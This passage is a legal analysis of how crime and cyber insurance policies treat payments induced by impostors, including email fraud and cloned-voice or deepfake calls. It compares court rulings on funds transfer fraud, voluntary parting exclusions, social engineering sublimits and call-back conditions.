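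In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings, L.L.C. v. Axis Insurance Company* (2021), an unpublished Fifth Circuit decision, the manufacturer had fairly careful procedures. Its chief financial officer received an email with new bank details for a regular supplier, earlier genuine correspondence, and a signed letter on the supplier's letterhead. He started two wires totaling about $1.025 million, a second employee confirmed them on the bank's website, and the chief operating officer approved them by phone with a bank representative. These safeguards helped the insurer because they showed that three people knew about the payments.

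The insurer, Axis, paid $100,000 under the policy's social engineering cover. The company wanted payment under its computer transfer fraud cover, which had a $1 million limit but required that the transfer occur without its "knowledge or consent". It argued that it had not known of the fraud. The judges rejected this argument because the clause referred to the transfer, and Axis could have written "knowledge of or consent to the Computer Transfer Fraud" instead. They thought the clause covered frauds that cause a computer to send money without the company's knowledge. The trial judge had rejected the company's funds transfer fraud claim for largely the same reason, and the appeal did not include that claim.

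The judges also compared the clause with the social engineering cover, which expressly protected an employee who relied in good faith on a false instruction. This comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because the policy allowed one loss to fall under more than one cover, with the highest limit applying. The $100,000 payment therefore did not by itself rule out a larger one.

Differences in wording do not fully explain why Medidata won. Its policy covered fraudulent instructions "purportedly issued by" the company, which if anything is harder for a deceived company to satisfy than the wording in Taylor & Lieberman. The Fifth Circuit suggested that the word "fraudulent" before "instructions" might make Medidata's ignorance of the fraud relevant, but Taylor & Lieberman's policy had that word too. The Medidata ruling on this point comes from a trial judge, because the Second Circuit affirmed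 on computer fraud grounds. Ernst & Haas gives the ruling some support. According to Troutman's *WTF?!* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused in that case to exclude fraudulent instructions to an employee because the policy itself did not exclude them.

A company can also win without persuading a court that consent obtained by deception is invalid. In *Valero Title Incorporated v. RLI Insurance Company* (Fifth Circuit, 2023, also unpublished), an escrow agent's employee was emailing a lender about a loan payoff when a fraudster posing as the lender's employee sent her false wiring details. She passed them to the bank, which wired $250,945.31.

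Valero's policy defined a fraudulent instruction in two relevant ways:

- a written instruction "issued by you" that someone else had "forged or altered" without the company's knowledge or consent
- a written instruction that only purported to come from the company

The insurer argued that neither applied because Valero had authorized the wire. The judges answered that this reading would give the words "issued by you" no effect, since every covered instruction would be one the company had not really issued. They concluded that the words had to cover an instruction that a fraudster falsified before the company sent it to the bank. The policy therefore covered the employee's deliberate order, because Valero had to be unaware only of the forgery.

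The phrase "forged or altered" may help less when the fraud happens by phone. If a caller using an executive's cloned voice reads out an account number and the clerk types it into a wire request, the bank receives a written instruction, but it is unclear whether anyone forged or altered it. In Valero, by contrast, the fraudster had sent written details that differed from the real lender's.

### The voluntary parting exclusion

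Under a voluntary parting exclusion the policyholder's argument is weaker still, because the clause usually mentions deceit. The lawyer Daniel Speights learned this after a hacker got into his South Carolina firm's email in September 2019 and, posing as Speights, asked the bookkeeper to wire $250,000 to Hong Kong. The bookkeeper, who had worked with Speights for four decades, asked questions. The hacker answered them from Speights's account and deleted the exchange so Speights would not see it, according to *Initial Brief of Appellant* (Solomons, 2024), which Speights's lawyer filed. Two days later Speights came into the office, and the bookkeeper mentioned a second transfer.

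The firm's business policy had an endorsement that covered theft of money and defined theft as "any act of stealing". The property section's exclusions also applied to the endorsement, and one of them excluded cover for voluntarily parting with property when "induced to do so by any fraudulent scheme, trick, device or false pretense". Speights argued that people act voluntarily only if they are aware of what they are doing.

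In *Daniel Speights v. Chubb Limited* (2026), the South Carolina Court of Appeals ruled for the insurer, which was Auto-Owners despite the case's name. The court held that the bookkeeper had intended to wire the money, even if the bookkeeper had not intended the outcome. It followed *Midlothian*, a 2020 Virginia case about a fake email from a company president, in which a federal trial judge found that the employee had authority to make such transfers and had made this one freely.

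The judges' reading, that a deceived payment is still voluntary, is hard to fault as a matter of language. If fraud made every payment involuntary, an exclusion for voluntary payments "induced" by fraud would never apply. Courts read exclusions narrowly and the insurer has to prove that one applies, which might help deceived policyholders more here than under funds transfer fraud cover, but neither rule changes what the words mean. The firm is left with theft cover that pays when a burglar takes the money but not when a con artist does, a result the judges accepted in almost those terms.

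The exclusion can still fail if another clause specifically covers the deception. Speights cited Morris James, a 2013 Delaware case in which a law firm deposited a client's forged check and wired the proceeds to a third party. The firm's policy covered forged checks and orders to pay, but also excluded losses from false pretenses. The judge found that the clauses conflicted and resolved the ambiguity in the firm's favor. Speights also had forgery cover, but it applied to false promises to pay, such as checks, and the South Carolina judges regarded the hacker's email and invoice as demands for payment.

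The decision is unpublished, but it fits with the federal trial rulings it cites from Virginia, New York, Ohio and Washington. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a site that sides with policyholders, calls the outcome part of a national trend. The site favors policyholders, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the insurers' success.

### Data typed by an authorized employee

Some policies avoid the argument about consent by excluding losses that involve an authorized employee entering data into a computer. Aqua Star, a seafood importer, lost $713,890 after a hacker broke into a shrimp supplier's computer system, apparently watched its emails, and sent new bank details from lookalike addresses. Aqua Star's treasury manager typed the details into a spreadsheet, which she used to get payments approved and to prepare the wires.

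Travelers had insured Aqua Star against computer fraud, but excluded loss resulting "directly or indirectly" from data entered by someone with authority to use the company's computer system. Lasnik (2016), in *Aqua Star (USA) Corp. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, held that the exclusion applied because the manager's spreadsheet entry was an indirect cause of the loss. Aqua Star objected that the manager could have written the number on a sticky note instead. The judge accepted that the exclusion might not have applied in that case, but the manager had used a spreadsheet. He also rejected the argument that the clause covered only inside jobs, because its wording had no such limit.

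The Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Aqua Star* (2018), a short unpublished decision. It assumed that the scheme was computer fraud but held that the exclusion defeated the claim. Aqua Star had invoked a Washington rule that can preserve cover when a covered peril sets off an excluded one, but the court saw the two supposed perils as one, the fraud itself.

The judges also applied the exclusion to the employees' use of company computers to authorize the wires, so the claim might have failed even if the payment details had been kept on paper instead of in a spreadsheet. The same insurer lost on a similar exclusion in American Tooling three months later, but only because of how that policy defined electronic data.

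In the running case, an exclusion like Aqua Star's could defeat the computer fraud claim however convincing the deepfake was. If the clerk had phoned the bank and read out the account number without typing it anywhere, the exclusion might not apply. Read literally, the clause would also exclude a payment that an employee typed at gunpoint. The clause is crude, but an insurer would find it easier to prove that an employee typed a number than that a payment was voluntary.

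### Two calls in the same cloned voice

Suppose a company has funds transfer fraud cover worded like Taylor & Lieberman's, which includes telephone instructions. In one case, a fraudster clones the finance chief's voice and phones the company's bank, which wires $900,000 to the fraudster's account. In another, the fraudster uses the same voice and script to phone a clerk at the company, who tells the bank to wire $900,000 to the same account.

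| What the cover requires | Clone phones the bank | Clone phones the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudulent instruction | The clone's request | The clone's request; the clerk's order is genuine but mistaken |
| Sent to a financial institution | Yes | Only the clerk's order |
| To pay from the company's account | Yes | Yes |
| Without the company's knowledge or consent | Yes, since nobody there knows | No under Taylor & Lieberman and Brick; yes if a court follows Medidata |

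The call to the clerk usually fails because no single instruction meets every requirement. The clone's request is fraudulent but goes to the clerk, while the clerk's order goes to the bank but comes from someone entitled to give it. If this cover has the same limit and retention as the company's computer fraud cover, the insurer pays $850,000 after the call to the bank. After the call to the clerk it pays nothing under this clause, and the company may have only its $100,000 social engineering sublimit. (Banking law may also treat the two calls differently.)

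A bank's attempt to verify a payment could even weaken the company's insurance claim. If the clone phones the bank to request a transfer and the bank calls the clerk to check, the clerk might confirm it because the clone has already told the clerk to expect the call. The company then knows about the transfer, and the insurer can cite Mississippi Silicon, where an executive also approved the wires by phone.

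### Is the line good underwriting?

The two results reflect a difference in risk. A fraudster who phones the bank has to get past the bank's security, which the company does not run, while one who phones the clerk has to get past the company's own payment controls. Insurers cannot easily observe how well staff follow those controls, and a company with generous cover has less reason to enforce them, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer that covers payments made by deceived employees can therefore sensibly ask more questions, charge a separate premium and leave more of the loss with the company.

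But the line excludes claims from careful and careless companies alike. Mississippi Silicon required three approvals, while the Brick took no independent steps to check the new account, and both claims failed because an employee had knowingly ordered the payment. Moral hazard would justify a larger retention, or a requirement to phone a known number before paying. It is a weaker reason for denying all cover under a clause called "funds transfer fraud", which a finance director could easily assume covers the most familiar kind of wire fraud.

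Property Insurance Coverage Law argues that insurers should include cover for payments made by deceived employees in their primary policies unless the buyer opts out. That would probably raise premiums, and some small firms would decline the cover. But they would know what they had declined, which seems better than learning from a denial letter that "theft" excludes payments an employee was deceived into making. Insurers that want to keep the present distinction could state more plainly that the policy applies when a fraudster deceives the bank but not when a fraudster deceives an employee.

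## Social engineering endorsements: definitions, conditions and limits

Many insurers now cover payments that employees are tricked into making through a separate endorsement with its own low limit. The insurer promises to pay when an employee relies in good faith on an impostor's instruction, so the company doesn't have to argue over whether the loss was computer fraud or whether it consented to the payment. The insurer specifies whom the impostor must impersonate, how the instruction must arrive and sometimes what staff must check before paying. Other clauses usually stop the company from claiming the same loss under coverage with higher limits.

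Insurers had good reason to write policies this way after policyholders won two appeals, Medidata and American Tooling, within two months in the summer of 2018, as the law firm Jones Day's *Insurance Coverage for Social Engineering Crimes* (2019) notes. An insurer that kept any-computer wording might now owe its full computer fraud limit whenever a clerk was fooled by an email. The American Tooling judges had said Travelers could use narrower wording, and a later Travelers policy did. The law firm Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* reports that this policy limited computer fraud to unauthorized entries made "directly into a Computer System" and excluded entries by employees acting on a fraudulent instruction.

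The separate cover is older than the 2018 rulings, though. The policy in *The Childrens Place, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Company*, a New Jersey case, took effect in March 2017 and included a section on "Fraudulently Induced Transfers". The rulings probably sped up a change insurers had already begun.

### Blue Compass and the $100,000 limit

In February 2022, SPD Construction was building a sales and service center for Blue Compass, which sells recreational vehicles. An email that seemed to come from SPD gave Blue Compass new bank details. Staff updated SPD's account information and used it to pay the next progress invoice, sending $1,251,068.34 to a fraudster.

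Blue Compass had a crime policy from Twin City Fire Insurance Company. The policy's "Deception Fraud" cover had a $100,000 limit and a $25,000 retention. Its computer and funds transfer fraud cover had a $2,000,000 limit and a $50,000 retention, and its forgery and theft covers had the same $2,000,000 limit. An exclusion denied cover for any loss resulting "directly or indirectly from Deception Fraud", except under the Deception Fraud cover itself. If a loss counted as Deception Fraud, Blue Compass could therefore claim no more than $100,000. Twin City paid that amount and refused the rest.

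To reach the larger limits, Blue Compass had to argue that it had not suffered Deception Fraud. The definition required someone to pose as an employee, an owner or one of four kinds of business contact. One of these was a vendor, defined as a business "that sells goods or services to the Insured". Blue Compass argued that a builder sells neither, since one dictionary defined a service as useful labor that does not produce a tangible commodity, and the builder was producing a building.

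The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company*, an unpublished decision of 5 June 2026. The judges accepted that some dictionary definitions supported Blue Compass, but held that people ordinarily use "services" for almost any work that one party does for another under an arrangement. Blue Compass's complaint had also described the invoices as covering "construction work performed". The judges refused to consider Blue Compass's argument that it had bought real property, because it had not developed that argument in the trial court.

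The court's reasoning is a little odd, because it found dictionary support for the company's reading but still called the word unambiguous. Texas law requires courts to adopt a policyholder's reading of an ambiguous exclusion if it is reasonable. Still, few people buying this policy would have doubted that their builder was a vendor. The company's reading would also have hurt other policyholders, since a business that paid someone posing as its builder could have lost its Deception Fraud cover.

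Under the computer fraud limit, the insurer would have paid $1,201,068.34, so another $1.1 million for Blue Compass depended on the meaning of "services". But winning that argument would only have removed the exclusion. The company would still have had to show that one of the larger covers applied to the loss, in the circuit that decided Apache and Mississippi Silicon.

### The $900,000 wire under each limit

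The company in the running case has the same limits and retentions as Blue Compass. Its clerk obeyed someone pretending to be the finance chief, who is an employee, so the loss would be Deception Fraud under Twin City's wording and the exclusion would rule out the $2,000,000 limit. An article in the National Law Review puts the common range for social engineering sublimits at $25,000 to $250,000. Assuming the same $25,000 retention across that range, the results are:

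| Cover that applies | Limit | Retention | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $850,000 | $50,000 |
| Social engineering, top of the common range | $250,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 |
| Social engineering, as in Blue Compass | $100,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Social engineering, bottom of the common range | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $875,000 |

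With a $100,000 limit and a $25,000 retention, the insurer pays $100,000 on any loss of $125,000 or more. That covers 80% of a $125,000 loss, 11% of the clerk's wire and 8% of what Blue Compass lost.

### Who the impostor must pretend to be

Blue Compass wanted a narrow definition of social engineering because losses outside it could fall under coverage with higher limits. Policyholders more often want a broad definition, because the endorsement is their only realistic source of payment.

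In May 2024 a man calling himself David Casteel asked a Mississippi law firm to collect a $158,850 debt owed to his company, Brooks Machinery. He signed a fee agreement, and the firm soon received what looked like an official check from the debtor. The man told the firm by phone and email to deduct its fee and wire him the balance. The firm wired $158,425, and the check came back unpaid. The real David Casteel had never contacted the firm, and the debt did not exist.

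On 31 March 2026, a federal judge ruled for the insurer in *Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, PLLC v. Spinnaker Insurance Company*. The firm's cyber policy covered emailed instructions "purporting to be from" an employee, or from someone who "exchanges, or is under contract to exchange" goods or services with the firm. The real Casteel had never been a client, so an impostor posing as Casteel was not posing as a client. If the impostor had himself become the client by signing the agreement, he was not impersonating one. The insurer read the clause as requiring three parties: the firm, a genuine client or vendor, and an impostor who came between them.

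The Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog objects that the judge effectively deleted the word "purporting" from the policy. Coverage depended on who the email appeared to come from, and it appeared to come from a client with a signed contract. That is a good point about the wording, and the firm could argue it on appeal. But the blog goes too far in suggesting that many or most scams would fall outside a policy that requires a genuine relationship, since fraudsters impersonated real suppliers of Blue Compass, Children's Place and Perry & Perry, a Texas builder discussed below. The ruling mainly removes cover for losses to invented clients who send bad checks, which may be a serious gap, especially for law firms.

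Star Title, a title company, was handling a Florida home sale in 2019 when an impostor posing as the seller's mortgage lender sent false instructions for paying off the loan. Two employees approved the payment, and the company lost about $181,000. Its endorsement covered impersonation of an "employee, customer, client or vendor", and in *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* (2022) the Eleventh Circuit held that the lender was none of these. According to Carlton Fields' *No Coverage Under Cybercrime Endorsement for Florida Fraudulent Wire Transfer*, the lender and the title company shared a client, but neither was the other's client.

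Title companies routinely pay off mortgage lenders, so a lender is one of the most useful parties for a thief to impersonate, but this endorsement omitted lenders. Valero, an escrow agent also deceived by a fake lender, recovered under a funds transfer clause that did not depend on Valero's relationship with the lender.

The fake lawyers in the New York indictment could raise the same problem. A fraudster who poses as the company's regular counsel is impersonating a vendor, but under the reasoning in Gore, one who poses as a lawyer the company has never hired may not be. The company would then have to base its claim on the fake chief executive's part in the instruction.

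### How the instruction arrives, and what it asks for

Spinnaker's policy in Gore covered only an instruction "transmitted via email", so a deepfake video call alone would not qualify. The policyholder might still recover if an email carried the account details, although the insurer could argue that the clerk had relied on the call. Star Title's endorsement was wider. It listed phone calls, emails, texts and "any other electronic instruction", which would naturally include a video call. Twin City's definition in Blue Compass did not mention the means of communication.

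Some endorsements also cover only certain kinds of request. Children's Place had cover for electronic, fax, telephone or written instructions from a supposed employee, customer, vendor or owner, but only if the instructions set or changed how the company made payments "to such" a person. That wording fits a fake supplier announcing a new bank account but, read literally, does not cover a fake finance chief who orders a payment to a third party, because the company is not paying the finance chief.

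### What staff must check

The endorsement in Children's Place also required call-back verification "at a predetermined telephone number" before the company sent the payment order. This was a condition precedent, so the insurer owed nothing under this cover unless the company met it.

A hacker infiltrated the email of Universal Apparel, a supplier in Thailand, and intercepted its correspondence with Children's Place. He altered a form to show his own bank account and different contact details for Universal, then sent a letter on Universal's letterhead explaining the change. In July 2017 Children's Place made two payments totaling $967,714.29. The requirement to call a predetermined number matters here because an employee who phoned the number on the altered form could have reached the hacker, as Apache's employee reached the criminals.

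Children's Place argued that the verification condition made the cover illusory, since nobody can successfully verify a false instruction. The New Jersey district court agreed that requiring success would be absurd, and read the clause as requiring only an attempt. But the company had not alleged that anyone had called or otherwise tried to verify the instruction, so the judge dismissed this part of the claim in 2019, with permission to amend it. The computer fraud claim survived because the judge assumed at that stage that the hacker had gained access to the company's system by intercepting emails. A company that fails the condition in its endorsement may therefore still have a claim under another cover, if no exclusion prevents it.

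Requiring only an attempt to verify a change of payment details keeps the cover from being self-defeating, but the range of insured losses is still narrow. If an employee phones the real supplier and someone competent answers, the fraud normally ends there. The insurer pays when the call fails to expose the fraud, perhaps because nobody picks up, the supplier's staff confirm the change carelessly, or the fraudster has changed the number on file.

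*The Ins and Outs of Social Engineering Coverage*, by the broker Brown & Brown, describes call-back verification as a requirement of many standard crime policies. Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe* (2023), written by lawyers who represent policyholders, accuses insurers of using such conditions to remove cover by stealth while still charging for it.

The chief executive of SJ Computers phoned a supplier about new bank details and left a voicemail. He had heard nothing by the payment deadline on the fraudulent invoices, so he paid them. Travelers accepted the claim under the company's social engineering cover. Under a condition like the one in Children's Place, the company could argue that the voicemail was an attempt to verify, but an insurer would reply that an attempt means little if the caller does not wait for an answer.

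Insurers also have reason to distrust a company's records of its checks. Crown Bank employees processed forged wire requests on forms indicating that someone had phoned the customer. Nobody had, and over $2 million left the customers' accounts. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Court Rejects Coverage for Phishing Loss Under Financial Institutions Bond* reports that the bank lost its claim under one policy, while the court asked for more argument on computer systems fraud. The ruling did not depend on the missing calls, but the case shows why an insurer might ask for phone logs as well as a completed form.

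Star Title's endorsement required the company to verify requests under its internal procedures. The insurer denied the claim partly on this ground, but the Eleventh Circuit decided the case on the lender's identity. Such a condition gives a company a perverse reason to keep its written procedures modest, because more demanding ones create more ways to lose cover.

Applied to a finance chief's deepfake on a video call, the four endorsements produce quite different results:

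| Policy | Impostor must pose as | Instruction must arrive by | Required check | Is the $900,000 wire covered, up to the sublimit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Compass | Employee, owner, vendor, customer, custodian or messenger | Any means | None in the definition | Yes |
| Gore | Employee, or someone who trades or has a contract with the company | Email | None in the definition | Not on the video call alone |
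| Star Title | Employee, customer, client or vendor | Phone, email, text or other electronic means | The company's own procedures | Only if the clerk followed them |
| Children's Place | Employee, customer, vendor or owner | Electronic, fax, phone or written message | Call to a predetermined number | Probably not, since the payment was not to the finance chief |

### Two transfers, one limit

A company that has lost several times its sublimit may argue that the fraud caused more than one loss. Perry & Perry received an email on 19 December 2023 that seemed to come from its steel supplier. The next day it paid $874,863.70 to the fraudsters' account in two transfers that matched two genuine invoices and were made one minute apart. Its insurers paid the $250,000 limit for cybercrime losses, and the company claimed a second $250,000 for the second transfer.

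In *Perry & Perry Builders, Inc. v. Cowbell Cyber, Inc.* (2026), a federal judge in Texas said the number of losses could not depend on the company's "own bookkeeping choices". Otherwise, the company might have recovered the whole amount by making five transfers to match five invoices. This reasoning is persuasive for two payments a minute apart, but it would be harder to apply to Children's Place, which paid on two dates three days apart, or to a fraudster who sends a new instruction each week.

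The judge relied mainly on an endorsement that made $250,000 the most the insurers would pay "regardless of the number" of incidents. He read it as a cap on cover for all the company's cyber losses in the policy period. On that reading, if an unrelated thief had struck six months later, the company would have had no cover left. Even a second payment from the insurers would have left more than $370,000 uninsured, as the National Law Review observed in *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026).

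In CiCi Enterprises (February 2026), however, another Texas federal court held that an endorsement with a ransomware sublimit did not cap the policy's extortion cover or its other insuring agreements. Phelps Dunbar's *When Cyber Sublimits Work* (2026) attributes the result to how the endorsement was framed and how it fitted with the rest of the policy.

### When two covers seem to apply

SJ Computers lost nearly $600,000 to someone posing as its supplier ERI Direct. The impersonator sent fake invoices to the purchasing manager, then hacked the manager's email account and forwarded them to the chief executive. The company's Travelers policy had a $100,000 limit for social engineering fraud and a $1 million limit for computer fraud. The company first claimed under the social engineering coverage, then changed its claim to computer fraud.

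In 2022, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the computer fraud claim in *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, even though the hacking made it stronger than claims where a fraudster merely sent an email. The judge reasoned that hacking the email account did not directly cause the loss, which came later, when the chief executive changed the payment details and paid. The policy excluded entries an employee made in reliance on a fraudulent instruction, and it made the two covers mutually exclusive. SJ Computers also questioned, much as Blue Compass had, whether anyone had established that ERI Direct was a vendor, but the judge rejected that argument.

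According to a passage that Lanterman (2022) quotes, the judge distinguished earlier decisions because none involved a policy with separate covers for computer fraud and social engineering. This considerably weakens Medidata and American Tooling as precedents for companies with newer policies. Those courts were asking whether a payment induced by deception could be computer fraud at all. If a policy has a separate, cheaper cover for such payments, a judge can reasonably infer that the parties meant the losses to fall under that cover.

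The policy wording must still support that inference. The Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, an Illinois nonprofit, manages the affairs of insolvent insurance companies. Hackers took over its chief financial officer's email account and used it to order eight transfers worth about $6.85 million. One of its insurers, HSB Specialty, acknowledged cover under a $250,000 social engineering sublimit but refused to pay under its computer fraud cover.

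A trial judge let the larger claim proceed in March 2025, as the law firm Simpson Thacher explains in *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses* (2025). The policy made computer fraud cover and social engineering cover mutually exclusive for only one kind of social engineering loss, and HSB had paid for another kind. The judge also thought each fraudulent email could be a computer crime, because sending an email means entering data. The Office later agreed to drop its claims against HSB, so no court made a final ruling on whether the larger cover applied.

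The Office did worse against its other insurer, Hartford, which had sold it a financial institution bond, a kind of crime policy for banks and insurers. The bond had two relevant riders (endorsements). Rider 13 covered loss from fraudulent entries or changes of data in the Office's computer system. Rider 17 covered payments made in reliance on a fraudulent email, but only if the email seemed to come from a customer or someone acting for one. It also excluded coverage under any part of the bond for all other losses from relying on a fraudulent emailed instruction.

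In *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, decided on 18 June 2026, the Seventh Circuit considered emails from a fake chief financial officer. Rider 17 did not cover them because they did not seem to come from a customer. The exclusion for fraudulent emailed instructions removed any cover that Rider 13 might have provided. The Office argued that the emails were sent within the organization rather than "to" it, because they came from an internal account. The court called this argument semantics.

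The Office's better argument was that, in context, the exclusion might have an implied limit on senders, because Rider 17 granted cover only for certain senders. The judges answered that the exclusion specified a recipient but no sender, and that exclusions can be wider than the cover they accompany. Rider 13 was not illusory either, because it still covered computer fraud that did not involve emailed instructions to the Office.

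The decision follows the policy's wording, but the result should alarm anyone buying an endorsement. Rider 17 gave the Office cover for losses caused by people impersonating customers, but it also added an exclusion for losses caused by people impersonating colleagues. Without Rider 17, the Office could at least have asked a court to apply Rider 13 to its loss of nearly $4 million. In Blue Compass, the exclusion and the smaller cover used the same definition, so a loss excluded from the larger limits would normally qualify for the $100,000. Hartford's exclusion was wider than its cover, and the Office's loss was excluded by the first without being covered by the second. The Office manages failed insurance companies and still ended up with this gap, so an ordinary finance director could easily miss it.

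### When someone else's money is stolen

Endorsements usually reimburse a company for money it sent, so they may not help if a fraudster impersonates the company and a customer sends the fraudster money. In March 2024, two Ohio home buyers wired $480,150 to someone posing as an employee of Heart of Gold Title. They sued the title company for negligence that October, alleging that it had failed to protect its communications against spoofing and interception.

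Heart of Gold had two cyber policies that covered its liability for security breaches, including the cost of defending a lawsuit. In *Spinnaker Insurance Company v. Heart of Gold Title, LLC* (2026), a federal judge held that neither policy applied. The first covered only claims made against the company and reported to the insurer before 7 August 2024, and the lawsuit came later. The second required notice within 30 days of discovering a situation that might lead to a covered loss, but the company investigated the fraud in the spring and did not notify the insurer until November. The second policy also excluded incidents the company knew about before the policy began.

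On this reading, prompt notice might not have been enough, because the buyers sued too late for the first policy and the company had learned of the fraud too early for the second. Heart of Gold cited an Ohio case warning that renewals should not trap a policyholder this way, but the judge distinguished it because that policy was worded differently. Cowbell, which administered these policies, was also a defendant in Gore and Perry, so the three March 2026 rulings may reflect forms connected with one business more than the whole market.

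NMHC, a New Mexico company, wired about $4.4 million to a hacker after receiving a fake invoice, and its creditor OptumRX sued when its own bills went unpaid. NMHC's insurer, Beazley, denied that its liability cover applied. According to Simpson Thacher's *Deeming Cyber Policy Ambiguous* (2025), an appellate court upheld a ruling that cover for damages to others "for a security breach" was ambiguous, so NMHC won. If other courts agree, a company that pays an impostor and is then sued by the real creditor might recover through its liability cover what a social engineering sublimit would not cover.

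### Do the caps and conditions encourage care?

Insurers can defend a low cap as a response to moral hazard, because the company still bears most of any large loss. The cap also covers more of an average loss than Blue Compass's experience suggests. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $123,000, and a policy with a $100,000 limit and a $25,000 retention would pay about $98,000 of that. The cap hurts companies that send unusually large wires, though some of them could have bought excess cover.

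The argument is weaker when an insurer adds a strict call-back condition to a low cap. In the running case, the company bears $800,000 of the loss if it meets the condition and $900,000 if it does not. A company that ignores an $800,000 risk is unlikely to change its habits to avoid losing another $100,000. With the $2,000,000 limit, the same condition would matter much more, because breaking it would raise the company's share from $50,000 to $900,000.

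A condition can still help in ways this arithmetic leaves out. The clerk does not personally bear the loss, and may find it easier to tell an impatient executive that the insurance requires a phone call than to say the request looks suspicious. For small frauds, where the cap hardly matters, losing cover also accounts for a larger share of the cost.

Some endorsements cover a loss only if the fraudster impersonated certain parties or used certain means of communication. These limits cannot be justified as a way to make policyholders more careful. Star Title had two employees approve its payment to a fraudster posing as a lender, and it would have been no more careful if the fraudster had posed as a client. The limits may help an insurer predict its losses, but they do little to prevent fraud and are easy for a buyer to misunderstand.

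A better endorsement would pay a small sum for any good-faith payment to an impostor and a much larger one if staff had first called a number on file to confirm the request. The larger limit would cost the insurer relatively little, since most of those calls would stop the fraud, and it would give the policyholder a reason to make them.

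## How crime and cyber policies treat cloned voices and faked video

Many policies define fraud partly by how the false instruction reaches the company. A policy that would cover a loss from a forged email can therefore fail to cover one from a live call by the same fraudster posing as the finance chief. Law360 pointed out in *AI Executive Scam Case Highlights Cyber Coverage Limits* (November 2026) that the New York indictment drew attention to the limits of insurance for such schemes. No court appears to have ruled on whether a crime or cyber policy covers a payment induced by an AI-generated voice or video. For now, the best evidence is policy wording, insurers' announcements, and a few cases about forged documents.

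### Instructions that must be in writing

Many older crime policies cover only fraudulent instructions sent by email or in writing, Dave Anderson of the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer says in Weaver and Sterba's *AI is Changing Cyber Risk* (2025). If the scam happens live over Zoom, Teams or WhatsApp, he says, insurers often deny cover or pay only under a small social engineering supplement. Policyholder lawyers such as Bennett and King, in *AI, Deepfakes, and Coverage Drift* (2025), therefore advise companies to negotiate definitions that include audio, video and real-time messaging.

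A company with the older wording should look for a written message from the fraudster. Fraudsters often send an email before the call, and many would rather type a long account number into the meeting chat than read it aloud. The insurer could reply that the clerk paid because of the face on the screen and that the message was "merely incidental", as the Fifth Circuit said of the email in Apache. If the fraudster wrote nothing, the company has no written instruction to rely on, and an automatic transcript of the meeting probably would not help because the company's own software wrote it.

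Forgery cover is even less likely to apply to a live call, since it usually requires a false signature or an altered document, and a spoken order involves neither.

### A video closing without AI

The pending court case most like a deepfake claim is about documents, and the impostor was a man with a fake driver's license. In June 2024 First Farmers Bank & Trust, an Indiana bank, lent $5.265 million to someone it believed was David Njoku, a football player with the Cleveland Browns. A notary met the impostor in person, checked the license and watched him sign the loan papers, while bank officials watched on Zoom, according to Romero's *Bank sues Berkley over denied $2.4 million claim in NFL impersonation fraud*. The signed papers were uploaded to a shared drive during the closing. The bank reviewed them there and wired the money the next day.

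The borrower made a few payments and then stopped. An FBI agent later told the bank that the signatures were an impostor's. The bank lost $2,418,594.27 after subtracting those payments and some recovered savings.

First Farmers claimed on its financial institution bond from Berkley Insurance Company. The bond covers forgery when the bank pays in good faith, relying on documents with forged signatures. A separate provision, on securities and guarantees, requires "actual physical possession" of the originals. Berkley refused to pay because the bank had seen only digital copies before sending the money. The bank argues that the notary was its representative, so it possessed the papers through her. It sued on 5 November 2025, according to Law360's *FIRST FARMERS BANK & TRUST CO. v. BERKLEY INSURANCE COMPANY* (2025), and no coverage ruling has emerged since.

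Crown Bank, the victim of forged wire requests, had a similar bond. Its definition of "original" excluded "electronic transmissions, even if received and printed", as Hinshaw & Culbertson explain. The bank had printed emailed PDFs of the forms and argued that each printout was a "first rendering", but the judge disagreed.

First Farmers has the better argument on possession, because ink originals existed and the notary, who arguably worked for the bank, was in the room with them. Her presence might save the claim even though she failed to stop the fraud. The bank's forgery claim may be easier still if that cover lacks the same possession condition. Berkley's reported defense does not depend on how convincing the impostor was. If a deepfake of Njoku had appeared on the screen and signed electronically, there would have been no paper to possess, and even a perfect likeness would not have helped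 the bank under the possession clause.

### Cover that requires a break-in

Cyber policies often require a failure of the company's network security. The law firm Kennedys warns in *Deepfake deception* (2026) that insurers may contend a deepfake involves no "security failure" or "network incident", because the fraudster deceives a person rather than breaching the network. Definitions of phishing may also require an email compromise. The company would then have to rely on narrower crime or media cover, if it has any.

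The insurers' argument is sound when the clause requires a security failure. A fraudster who joins a meeting through a link the clerk sent has not broken into anything. If the fraudster started the meeting from the finance chief's hijacked account, the company could point to a breach, but it would still have to show that the breach caused the loss. SJ Computers failed to show this after a thief hacked its purchasing manager's email.

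Adding the words "artificial intelligence" to such a clause does not necessarily help. The cyber insurer Coalition sold a Rotary district in Canada a policy with an "Affirmative AI Endorsement". The endorsement defines an "AI security event" as a "failure of security of computer systems" caused by AI (*2025 CYBER RENEWAL POLICY DOCUMENTS*, 2025). A cloned voice on the phone causes no such failure, so the clerk's company would have to rely on the part of the endorsement that deals with payments.

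### A voice without a name, and a face that belongs to nobody

Social engineering cover usually applies only if the fraudster poses as one of the types of people or businesses listed in the policy. In the Rotary policy, the instruction must purport to come from "you or your vendors, business partners, or clients", and the fraudster must be impersonating that party. Using a clone of the policyholder's real finance chief should meet this condition.

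If the caller never gives a name but the clerk recognizes the voice as the finance chief's, the instruction still purports to come from the finance chief, because the voice identifies the caller as a signature would identify the writer of a letter. This is difficult to prove without a recording, since the company has only the clerk's memory of how the caller sounded.

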